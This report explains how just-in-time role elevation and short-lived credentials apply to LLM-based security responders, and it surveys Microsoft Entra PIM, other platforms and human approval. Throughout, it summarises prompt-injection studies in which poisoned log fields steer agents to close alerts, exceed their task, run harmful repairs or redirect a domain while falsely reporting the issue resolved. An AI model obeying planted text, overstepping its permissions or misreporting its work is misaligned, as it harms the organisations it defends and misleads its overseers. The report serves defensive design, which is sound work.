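# Just-in-time elevation and short-lived credentials for automated security responders

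## What are just-in-time elevation and short-lived credentials, and why use them for automated responders?

Just-in-time elevation means granting a user or program extra permissions only when it needs them and withdrawing them afterwards. A short-lived credential is a digital pass that expires after a set time, often minutes or hours. Organisations adopted both to limit the damage an intruder can do with an administrator's account. They now also run automated responders, which are software agents that read security data and can cut a machine or person off from the network, sometimes without waiting for a human. These agents need powerful permissions only occasionally, so temporary access is an obvious thing to try.

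Many of these agents now run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model picks an action, and the software around it carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before picking the next one.

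### From alert to containment

Suppose an employee in accounts opens an attachment late one evening, and a hidden program starts on the laptop. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records each machine's processes and connections, records a word processor launching a command shell and the shell contacting an unfamiliar server. Ten minutes later, somebody logs in to the employee's account from another country. That login appears in the identity platform, which holds the organisation's accounts and controls who can open what. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects records from both products and dozens of other sources. It links the events because they involve the same person, and raises an alert.

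The automated responder receives the alert, searches the SIEM for other machines that contacted the same server, fetches the list of running processes through the EDR product, and looks up the employee's recent logins in the identity platform. The evidence points to an intrusion, so the responder uses the EDR product to isolate the laptop, which can then reach only the security team's tools. It also uses the identity platform to revoke the employee's open sessions and disable the account. These last three steps are containment actions, which limit the intrusion and leave the repair for later.

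Researchers have built systems that do most of what this story describes. The agents in *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for investigating alerts, can query all three kinds of product, along with email, threat-intelligence and other tools, and then write a report. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also acts. Its model reads an incident record and an excerpt of the original log, then chooses from a fixed list of actions: block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that operators prepared in advance. The defender agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study that pits AI attackers against AI defenders, is less restricted. It can isolate machines and replace credentials, and it holds administrative credentials from the start.

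### Identities, roles and tokens

A product makes two separate checks before it carries out a request. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may do what it is asking to do. People often confuse the two. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the distinction matters for agents because an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for the request it is making.

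Authorization usually works through roles. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "may isolate machines and read alerts", that an organisation assigns to accounts instead of granting each permission separately. Programs also have accounts, usually called workload identities.

Once a caller has authenticated, the identity platform issues an access token, a signed piece of data with an expiry time, and the program presents it with every request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, much as a cinema ticket does. (Key-bound tokens work only together with proof of possessing a particular private key.)

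Standing privilege is a permission that is active all the time, whether or not anyone is using it. If the responder in the example permanently holds the right to disable accounts, it can disable them even when no alert is open. Removing standing privilege requires making the role itself temporary. Short-lived tokens alone aren't enough, because a program with a permanent role can get a new one-hour token every hour for years.

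### From permanent administrators to temporary roles

Temporary roles were first introduced for human administrators. Organisations used to keep their administrators permanently in a powerful group. The administrators read email and browsed the web from accounts that could also reset anyone's password, so an intruder who captured one of those accounts at any hour immediately had all of its permissions. Permanent membership also violated the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. Even if a permanent administrator has the right permissions for the job, they keep those permissions when they have no job to do.

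Just-in-time elevation adds a time limit to the principle of least privilege. An administrator's everyday account has ordinary permissions plus an eligible role, which the administrator can activate for a limited period called the elevation window. Someone who activates a role for two hours a week holds it about 1.2% of the time (2 of 168 hours), so a thief who captures the account at a random moment will almost always get only ordinary permissions. The thief can still wait for an elevation window or try to activate the role, so activation commonly requires fresh proof of identity and sometimes a colleague's approval.

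That reasoning assumes that the attacker is an outsider who has obtained someone else's credentials, and that the timing of the attack is unrelated to the timing of the elevation. Both assumptions hold less well for automated responders.

### Stolen credentials and manipulated agents

In credential theft, an outsider obtains the agent's token and uses it from another machine. The token may have leaked into a log file, or malware may have copied it from memory. Expiry limits how long the thief can use it. If a token lasts an hour and a thief copies it twenty minutes after issue, the thief has forty minutes, unless they can also obtain new tokens. The theft may also leave traces, because the requests come from an unfamiliar machine.

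In manipulation, the attacker places text in a log, file or alert that the agent reads during its work. The agent follows the text and makes the harmful request itself, from its usual machine and with its own valid credentials, so the attacker never touches the token. This report calls such an agent a *manipulated agent*. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on shared supercomputers, gives an example. A user asks an agent to find out why a computing job failed in one project, and a poisoned log leads the agent to open files in another project that the user also belongs to. The operating system may record only permitted activity by that user. The agent has gone beyond its task, but conventional controls mostly have no record of what the task was.

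Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The program's credentials are valid throughout, so checking them doesn't reveal the misuse.

Responders are unusually exposed to manipulation because they read text that attackers can write. A web server's log contains the address a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request. A login record contains the username somebody typed. As Pandey and Bhujang (2026) observe in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the attacker writes all of these fields and the defender's systems store them by design. An attacker who hides text in a document must still get it to the victim's agent, whereas an intrusion attempt delivers the text even if it fails. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) adds firewall block logs,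 phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets to the list. All four of the general-purpose agents that Pirch and colleagues tested also put trusted instructions and untrusted data into one shared text for the model to read.

An attacker who manipulates an agent can also steal credentials and then use them without the agent. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the Israeli startup Tenet showed a planted alert that led a coding agent to run the attacker's command and hand over cloud credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* (2026).

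### A steered triage agent

In November 2026, Canale ran one of the more careful tests of how often planted text works against a current model, described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). He simulated a large company's infrastructure, with 35 log sources that produce about 415,000 events a day, and mixed in 26 types of attack along with harmless activity that resembles them. Detection software reduced the events to alerts. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and instructions to treat every field as untrusted data. If the model classified an alert as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closed without an analyst seeing it.

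Canale first added fixed, instruction-like text to fields that an attacker can write. Google's Gemini 4, used as the triage model, closed no alerts because of this text. He then gave the attacker a model that proposed a text and revised it using only the verdict. Gemini 4 closed 4 of the 28 attack cases in this test without any planted text. Of the other 24, it closed 17%, about four cases, at the attacker's first attempt and no more by the fourth. A smaller Google model did worse, closing 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight. The texts that worked gave an innocent explanation for the suspicious activity rather than instructions, and the rule about untrusted data is little help against a false statement that looks like ordinary evidence.

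The attacker's share fell to 8% when Canale added a fixed policy that let Gemini 4 close an alert only at a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9. In his complete detection system, the attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but each of those two attacks had also set off another alert that the attacker could not reach.

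The sample is small, and four cases out of 24 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 36%. The environment is also a simulation, and the attacker learned each verdict, which a real outsider often could not. The larger limitation here is that this agent only sorts alerts, so it has no containment actions to misuse.

Attack success rates are higher in tests on agents that can act, but the evidence is weaker. In another part of Tenet's demonstration, a firewall blocked a hostile request and recorded it word for word. An agent that reviewed the event then redirected the organisation's internet domain to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. According to SecurityWeek, Tenet counted nine successes in ten tries against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that is a small sample, and Tenet sells protection against rogue agents. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini,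 Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes 180 trials on agents that diagnose faults in IT systems and propose or carry out repairs. In 90% of them, the agent chose the harmful repair that the attacker wanted. The models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now several generations old, and the attacks stopped working entirely once the researchers replaced user-supplied text in the logs with neutral placeholders.

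How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and tested eight models as debugging agents, intercepting the models' commands before they could run. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none, but it issued other dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of trials. These studies don't establish a general success rate, but they support planning for a rate above zero, particularly because attackers lose very little when an attempt fails.

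### What temporary access can change

Temporary access limits the harm an agent can do when it mistakes deception for evidence, by changing what the agent may do, for how long, and how fast somebody can stop it. It does not make the model any better at telling the two apart.

An agent that can only read logs until it is granted more access cannot disable an account, even if an attacker is steering it. Just-in-time elevation therefore limits one of the attacks that Koutidis and colleagues guard against, in which an attacker plants text that leads the agent to contain a healthy machine and cause an outage. It does not prevent the failure that Canale measured, because closing alerts is part of a triage agent's everyday work and the agent has that permission with or without elevation.

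The comparison with human administrators is weakest for the length of the elevation window. The 1.2% figure applies to a thief who arrives at a random time. An attacker who manipulates a responder can choose the time, because his own activity can set off the alert. In the experiments of Pasquini and colleagues, more than 100 web errors within a minute triggered an alert, and the requests that planted the attacker's text also produced the errors. If an alert prompts the elevation, the window opens just as the agent begins to read what the attacker wrote. A shorter window still limits how long the misuse can last, but it no longer makes the attacker unlikely to find the role active.

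An agent can keep acting during the revocation delay, the time between the decision to withdraw its access and the moment the product refuses its requests. This delay can be longer than people expect, because a product that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires. In Canale's measurements, Gemini 4 took 6.1 seconds per alert. At that pace, it could make about 49 more decisions during a five-minute delay.

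## Can a non-human agent activate a privileged role the way an administrator does?

Until November 2026, only people could activate eligible roles in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity platform. Microsoft then extended activation to AI agents in a preview, a trial release that customers can use before the product is finished. The change is of limited use for automated responders because, as of June 2026, Microsoft's list of the Entra roles that agents may hold included none of the roles meant for disabling an employee's account.

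Entra's rules apply to far more than Microsoft's own agents. Microsoft (2026) announced in *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* that agents built on platforms from Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others would automatically receive an Entra identity, with the rollout finishing in December. Customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May.

### How a person activates a role

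Entra handles temporary roles through Privileged Identity Management (PIM). In the earlier example, a human analyst might want to disable the account of the employee whose laptop was infected. If the analyst is only eligible for the role that allows this, they activate it as follows.

1. Well before the incident, an administrator makes the analyst eligible and sets the conditions for activation. Microsoft's deployment guide lists a maximum duration, multifactor authentication, a written justification, a ticket number and approval.
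2. On the night, the analyst opens a page called "My roles", finds the role and selects "Activate".
3. Entra asks for multifactor authentication, which means a second proof of identity on top of the password, such as a fingerprint or a prompt on a phone. According to Microsoft's training exercise, the analyst does this only once per session.
4. The analyst types a reason for needing the role.
5. If the role has an approval gate, the request waits for a designated approver. An organisation can name several approvers, but the first one to answer settles the request, and Microsoft's *Lab 26* states that PIM cannot require two people to agree.
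6. PIM converts the eligible role into an active assignment with an end time. The organisation chooses the maximum, which for an Entra role is at most 24 hours.
7. At the end time, PIM removes the active assignment and the analyst is merely eligible again.

A script can activate a role without anyone selecting a button on a page, because PIM also accepts activation requests through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud services. Expiry doesn't need a person either, but in *Microsoft Entra PIM adds support for application roles*, Bradley (2026) warns that an application can keep its own session open after the activation behind it has expired.

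Multifactor authentication assumes the user is a person. Software has no phone or fingerprint, and proves its identity with a stored secret, a certificate or a credential from another platform. An organisation could give an agent a second secret, but the same machine would probably hold both. A second factor also helps to tell an account's owner from a thief, so it wouldn't catch a manipulated agent, which would pass as the owner.

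Requiring a written reason also assumes a human requester, though less obviously. A language model can write a fluent justification in seconds, so the requirement is no obstacle to it. The requirement is useful with people because an administrator usually knows why they want the role, and a colleague can hold them accountable for their answer afterwards. A manipulated agent may repeat the attacker's explanation. The texts that worked in Canale's tests were plausible accounts of suspicious activity, much like a good justification.

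Approval assumes a human approver. In Azure Lighthouse, which lets an outside company manage a customer's cloud resources, a software account can't be an approver and nobody can approve their own access, according to *Create eligible authorizations*. The same page gives an elevation window of between 30 minutes and 8 hours, and notes that if an organisation names no approvers, the user can activate the role at any time.

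### The rule against software

A service principal is a type of workload identity, the account that an application has in an organisation's Entra directory. A managed identity is a service principal whose credentials Microsoft creates and replaces, so developers never have to handle them.

Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* allows eligible assignments for users but not for applications, service principals or managed identities, "because they can't perform the activation steps". That page covers Azure roles, which control resources such as servers and storage in Microsoft's cloud. Entra roles control the directory itself, including people's accounts. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management* applies the same rule to both kinds of role and to groups, but still allows a service principal to receive an active assignment that ends at a set time.

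Microsoft's explanation holds for a role that requires multifactor authentication. It is less convincing for a role that requires only a written reason, because a program could submit one through Microsoft Graph. But letting software activate such a role would achieve little. An agent that can activate a role at any time effectively always has it, and an attacker who controls the agent needs only one more request to use it. The organisation would gain an end time and an entry in the activation log, but no barrier unless activation also required approval from outside the agent.

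The rule still stood in Microsoft's documentation in May 2026. On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2026) announced that PIM now covered AI agents, in preview. The announcement does not mention service principals or managed identities in general. Agent identities are a special kind of service principal, so Microsoft appears to have exempted them and kept the rule for other software. An organisation whose responder runs under an ordinary managed identity should assume that the responder still cannot activate a role.

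### What the November preview allows

*PIM for AI agents* (2026), by Anuj Chaudhary, an engineer who worked on the feature, describes how an agent requests privileged access through PIM. An administrator replaces the agent's permanent permissions with just-in-time access, which the agent requests when needed. PIM can then call a custom extension, a check that the organisation writes itself, which might look for a valid ticket number or source-code commit. Depending on the result, PIM approves the request automatically or sends it to a person.

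The ticket check partly serves the purpose for an agent that the fingerprint and written reason serve for people. This is reasonable because the evidence comes from a system other than the agent. Microsoft (2026) announced the general release of custom extensions in *What's new in Microsoft Entra: December 2026*, so organisations no longer need a preview to use them.

A ticket is weaker evidence for a security responder than for most other agents. If a coding agent asks to change a production server, a valid ticket usually means that a person planned the change. But many security teams have their tools open a ticket automatically for each serious alert, so an attacker who sets off the alert also creates the ticket, and the check passes. The ticket shows that something happened, but not that the agent has picked the right account to disable. An extension could also require, for example, evidence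 from a second product that the attacker couldn't have written to.

Chaudhary also describes a "PIM-only mode", which prevents administrators from creating standing assignments. This may be the more useful feature, because temporary access accomplishes nothing if somebody also gives the agent the same role permanently and forgets to remove it. Another addition selects the least privileged role for the requester's task. With a manipulated agent, this helps only if the task description comes from another source.

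Microsoft has a more ambitious design called Dynamic Permissions, in which an agent starts with little or no authority and receives permissions for one approved task. It was barely available by the end of the year. When Bradley (2026) tried the preview for *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, the portal focused on finding excessive permissions. It did not support many types of resource, and for some applications it returned only "Unable to check".

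### Which roles an agent identity may hold

An agent can activate a role only if Entra lets it hold that role. In *Authorization in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Microsoft explains that many powerful permissions were designed for human administrators acting with careful intent, and that an agent with those permissions might delete users or change security settings. Microsoft therefore published a list of the Entra roles that agent identities may hold. The June 2026 version has more than 80 entries.

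The allowed list covers the investigative part of a responder's job fairly well. It includes Security Reader and Global Reader, which let an agent view security information and settings without changing them. It mostly lacks roles for containment. Microsoft's examples of roles that agents can't have include Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. Security Operator and Security Administrator are neither on the allowed list nor among the examples of blocked roles.

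Microsoft doesn't allow custom roles for agent identities, so an organisation can't create a role that only disables accounts and assign it to the responder. Agent identities also can't join role-assignable groups, which pass an Entra role on to their members.

Microsoft has just created a role suited to automated responders, called Entra SOC Identity Responder (a SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles alerts). *Whats New* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, dates the role to June 2026. *Least privileged roles by task* (2026) lists it as the least privileged role for containing identities during an incident. Microsoft had first planned to give the Security Operator role new powers that included disabling users, revoking sessions and forcing password resets. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that the new role includes most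 of these powers.

The new role also lets its holder act only on non-administrative accounts, a limit that would suit an agent. *Privileged Roles Permissions* (2026) records the same limit for Security Operator and Security Administrator. A manipulated agent with this role could lock out ordinary staff, but not the administrators who would have to repair the damage. The role is absent from the June list of roles for agents. Microsoft may simply have written the list before it added the role, so the current version is worth checking.

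Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) gives reasons to doubt Microsoft's description of the permitted roles as lower privileged. Its tester found that an agent identity could become Exchange Administrator, which controls the organisation's email, or Windows 365 Administrator, which can manage security groups. Compass Security saw no restrictions on Azure roles. An agent could be Owner of cloud resources and, if manipulated, could delete servers, which is arguably worse than disabling a few accounts.

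Programs can also receive permissions directly on an interface such as Microsoft Graph, without holding any role. Microsoft suggests this where no suitable role exists. It blocks the Graph permission that gives full control of all user accounts. But when Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to an agent identity, Entra blocked only 97 (about 9%). The 944 it allowed included a few that let an agent change role assignments.

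Microsoft Graph also has a narrower permission that only enables and disables accounts. An organisation should test whether Entra accepts this permission for its agent before concluding that the agent can never contain a user.

### Other ways to give an agent temporary access

Four other routes predate the November preview and remain the main options for software that can't use it. They differ most in how long access lasts.

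| Route | Who starts it | Who must agree | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access package | The agent, its sponsor or an administrator | Approvers in one to three stages | Days to months |
| Active assignment made by another system | A workflow or governance product | Whoever or whatever the workflow consults | Hours to months |
| A person's activated role, used on that person's behalf | The person | An approver, if the role requires one | Hours |
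| The agent's own user account | An administrator, once | Nobody at the time of use | Months, or until somebody removes the access |

An access package is a bundle of permissions that an identity can request and hold for a limited time. In Microsoft's instructions for agents, an administrator puts group memberships, Entra roles or API permissions into the package, decides who may request it, chooses one, two or three approval stages, and sets an expiry period. An agent identity can request the package programmatically, or its sponsor, the person responsible for the agent, can request it on the agent's behalf. An administrator can also assign the package without a request. Once the approvers accept a request, the agent has the permissions until the expiry date.

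Access packages have two advantages over role activation. They can require several approvals in sequence, whereas PIM accepts the first approver's answer. They are also open to ordinary service principals if an administrator adds a separate request policy for them. The Entra roles in a package must still come from the list for agents, so a package cannot give a responder the User Administrator role. However, it can include API permissions, such as the right to isolate machines in Microsoft's EDR product, Defender.

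The design suits regular work, such as a customer-support agent that needs the same access all quarter, better than emergencies. As the expiry date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension or let the access lapse. An organisation could set the expiry to a few hours, but then a responder might need a new approval for each incident. If it sets the expiry to three months, the responder in practice has standing privilege for that period.

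For the request policy, Microsoft instructs the administrator to select "All agents", which lets every agent in the directory request the package. An agent that summarises email could then request the containment package, and only the approvers could stop it from getting access.

The second route uses the exception in Microsoft's rule, the active assignment with an end time. In outline, the responder would request the role from a separate workflow, or the SIEM would trigger the workflow when it raises an alert. The workflow would apply its own checks and call PIM's API, which Microsoft lets applications call without a signed-in user. PIM would activate the role immediately, with no activation steps for the responder, and remove it at the end time.

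This comes closest to just-in-time elevation for software, and whoever builds the workflow decides how long the role lasts. If the workflow also removes the role as soon as the work is finished, that can be just minutes. Careless settings can make it much longer. SailPoint's *Azure PIM Provisioning Policy*, written for a product that manages access across many systems, lists 8 hours, a week, six months and "permanent" as possible lengths for a role assignment. The default for an active role is 180 days, which PIM calls "time-limited", just as it does an 8-hour assignment.

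The workflow needs permission to grant roles, which makes it an attractive target. It should at least run under a different identity from the responder and should not read the raw logs, because text in them that manipulates the responder could also manipulate the workflow that decides its access.

In the third route, a person activates the role and the agent works on that person's behalf. The analyst completes the usual steps, including the fingerprint check, and signs in to an application that has permission to use the agent. The application passes proof of that sign-in to the agent, which exchanges it for an access token representing both the analyst and the agent. What the agent can do depends on its permissions for acting on users' behalf and on the analyst's own access at that moment. Microsoft states that the agent cannot exceed the user's access. When the analyst's role expires after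 a few hours, the agent also loses the access that role provided, though existing tokens may take some time to stop working.

This keeps a person in the activation steps that assume a human user. It also lets an agent benefit from a role it couldn't hold itself, although Entra blocks some permissions for agents even when they act for a user. The drawback is that if an attack starts at three in the morning, the agent can do no more than investigate until an analyst signs in.

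A less obvious drawback is that the role applies to every ordinary account in the directory, even if the analyst activates it to disable only one. If the agent reads a poisoned log while the role is active, it can misuse whatever part of the role its own permissions cover. Multifactor authentication confirms that the analyst was present at activation but does not check what the agent reads afterwards.

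The last route gives the agent its own user account, which Entra calls an agent user. This account exists alongside the agent identity for systems that require a person's account. The agent first authenticates as its agent identity and then obtains a token for the user account. Compass Security found that Entra applies the same role restrictions to agent users as to agent identities. Agent users otherwise appear to behave like regular users, although the tester did not examine this extensively.

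An agent user makes some systems easier to reach, but it doesn't make access temporary. If an administrator adds the account to a group, it stays there until somebody removes it or the assignment expires. An administrator can give access an expiry date by assigning an access package to the agent's user account. As a shortcut, an organisation might create an ordinary employee account for the responder, exempt it from multifactor authentication and make it eligible for a role. PIM would then treat the agent as a person, even though the organisation had switched off one of the steps designed for a person.

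### How other platforms treat software

In Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, an administrator creates an "entitlement" that specifies the available roles, who may request them and the maximum duration. The requesters can include service accounts, Google's name for workload identities, so an automated job can raise its own permissions when it needs them. For each entitlement, an organisation can name approvers or have requests granted automatically.

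HashiCorp Vault, a product that stores and issues credentials, is also designed to take requests from software. Once a program proves its identity, Vault can create a new database or cloud credential and revoke it when its term ends. Vault usually grants or denies the request according to a policy that an administrator wrote in advance. The enterprise edition can also hold a request until designated people have authorised it.

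Amazon Web Services (AWS) has no separate activation step for software. A program requests to "assume" a role and receives credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with a default of one hour. Each role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it, and AWS checks the request against its policies without human approval. A responder on the list can therefore get credentials at any hour, but it can also assume the role again as soon as they expire, so it still has standing privilege.

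## Does human approval stop a manipulated agent from gaining privileges?

Human approval stops some harmful requests, but people approve too many for it to be the only barrier. In three experiments published in 2026, participants approved 24% to 86% of the harmful or unauthorised actions that an agent proposed. The experiments are hard to compare, and none tested security staff deciding whether a responder should get a role, so the rate in that setting is unknown.

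Suppose the automated responder from the earlier example requests a role that can disable accounts, and an analyst on the night shift reviews the request. The approval gate depends on the analyst understanding what the role would allow, knowing something about the incident that the attacker couldn't have written, and considering the request instead of approving it out of habit. Planted text can mislead the analyst as well as the agent. An agent can also make requests far more often than a human colleague would, which makes habitual approval more likely.

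### Approval by habit

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to an often-quoted figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated replacement for those prompts. At the time, the agent by default asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts or users the figure covers, or over what period. The figure also includes prompts for harmless commands, so it doesn't mean that users approve 93% of dangerous ones. Someone who read every prompt carefully might approve just as many if nearly all the commands were safe.

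A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. People seem to engage more with a whole plan than with a single command, although they may also reject a plan because they would have designed the software differently.

The same article reports a more direct test, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. One prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users might do better than 13.6%, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic was making the case for its automated checker. Low stakes are less likely to explain the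 decline over a session, because the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

Many people also avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents handling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, for example because the user had switched off prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An organisation therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that its responder is safe.

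Data on login prompts suggest that fatigue only partly explains why people approve malicious requests. An attacker who has stolen a password can send authentication requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA?* draws on 15,000 such attacks between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5%. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. In the United States, the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people were logging in anyway and a prompt looked normal. A responder's request during an incident would look normal for the same reason. Despite the low acceptance rate, accepted fraudulent prompts were the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Talos's response team handled in the first quarter of 2024.

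Evidence is mixed on whether frequent false alarms make people worse at judging alerts. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers at a university judged simulated alerts about logins from two distant cities. Half the alerts were false for one group (25 of 50) and 86% were false for the other (43 of 50). With more false alarms, the median share of escalated alerts that were real attacks fell from 80% to 33%, and the work took about 40% longer. Much of that drop occurred because the second group saw fewer real attacks, so even equally accurate people would have escalated a higher proportion of false alarms. Average accuracy was almost identical (75% and 76%), and the second group did not miss significantly more attacks. But each session lasted only an hour, and the paper cites earlier phishing research in which detection suffered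 when 99% of messages were harmless.

Experienced analysts can also regularly disagree with an agent, at least under good conditions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigated alerts and drafted reports in a working university security operations centre. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets. They reused some or all of the agent's text on 91% of tickets but kept its recommended action on only 69%. On the other 34, they deleted the recommendation and filed the report with no action. They often knew things the agent didn't. For example, 15 of the alerts it called uncertain concerned a tunnelling service that students on that network commonly run.

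This is evidence that analysts do not approve everything an agent suggests, although worries about over-reliance among the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) might suggest that they do. However, the analysts were volunteers who chose their own tickets, and no one in the study deliberately tried to manipulate the agent.

### What the request tells the approver

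A person can read a request carefully and still approve something harmful, because the harm may depend on what happened earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report", which it then asks to send to the auditor. Nothing in the request reveals the problem, because the user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary.

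The study gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person decided on six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
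| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the event log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than an analyst would normally see, so people may be less alert in practice.

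A request for a role is harder to judge than a request for a single action, such as "Send this file to the auditor." A role such as Entra SOC Identity Responder covers every ordinary account, even if only one needs disabling. A grant for one action on one named account would give the analyst something specific to check.

Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily stop them from approving actions they didn't request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on each action separately approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40.3%). Another group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data,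 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to a prompt. This group let through 148 unrequested actions, 133 of which they had personally approved.

### Why the agent's own reason is weak evidence

An attacker who manipulates an agent into requesting a role also influences the reason it gives. Suppose an attacker wants to lock out the engineer who could stop the intrusion, and plants log entries suggesting that the engineer's account is copying customer data to an outside server. The responder then asks for permission to disable the account "to prevent further data loss". An analyst who checks the log will find entries that support the request, but the attacker wrote them, so they are not independent evidence for it.

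An attacker can exploit this even if the agent has no permission to act. Pandey and Bhujang consider an agent that only classifies events, summarises incidents and recommends fixes. Planted text could make its summary omit or play down an attack, which might mislead the human analyst who relies on it.

People also rarely notice that an agent is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with compromised agents, such as choosing a job candidate after a hidden note in a résumé had influenced the agent. With a single warning at the start, people noticed something unusual in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted the work raised this to 25.0%. Under the initial warning, technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants (6.8% against 9.6%). The gap is too small to show that expertise hurts, but the results give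 no sign that it helps. A designated approver would presumably be more suspicious than these participants, who were busy with another task.

Anthropic gives its automated checker for coding agents the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the checker to a bad decision, and the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

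A human approver could follow the same rule and judge the action without reading the agent's argument. But when the agent is a security responder, the approver often has no user message to compare the action with, because an alert started the work. The attacker may have caused that alert, so the approver needs a trustworthy description of the task from another source.

### Requests built from facts the agent cannot write

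*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that the service issuing an agent's credentials should write the explanation for the approver. This report calls such a service a *credential broker* if it is trusted, sits outside the agent, decides on requests and issues short-lived credentials. The broker would base the explanation on facts it already holds, such as the assigned task, the permissions requested and what the agent has had access to during the session.

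In the example of the engineer, the analyst would see facts about the request instead of a paragraph about data loss. The request might show that the original alert concerned a laptop in the accounts department, that the agent is now asking to disable an engineer's account, that this account has never logged in to that laptop, and that the agent has made four similar requests in ten minutes. The analyst can see that the request doesn't fit the task without working out whether the log is accurate.

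The broker should take its facts from sources that an outsider can't normally write to, such as the organisation's staff directory and device inventory. A username in a failed login or the title of an alert may contain text written by the attacker, even when it arrives through a trusted product.

The university study by Banstola and colleagues offers some practical support for showing evidence that the model did not write. In the first four weeks or so, analysts used the agent on only three of the tickets studied. The researchers then changed the software around the model to attach a screenshot of each source it consulted, and analysts used the agent on 105 tickets over the next nine weeks. The model could produce only text, so it could not have faked the screenshots. In one case, however, it invented a suspicious web address in its text, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where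 the address had come from. Screenshots would help less against planted text, because a genuine screenshot of a poisoned log still shows the attacker's words.

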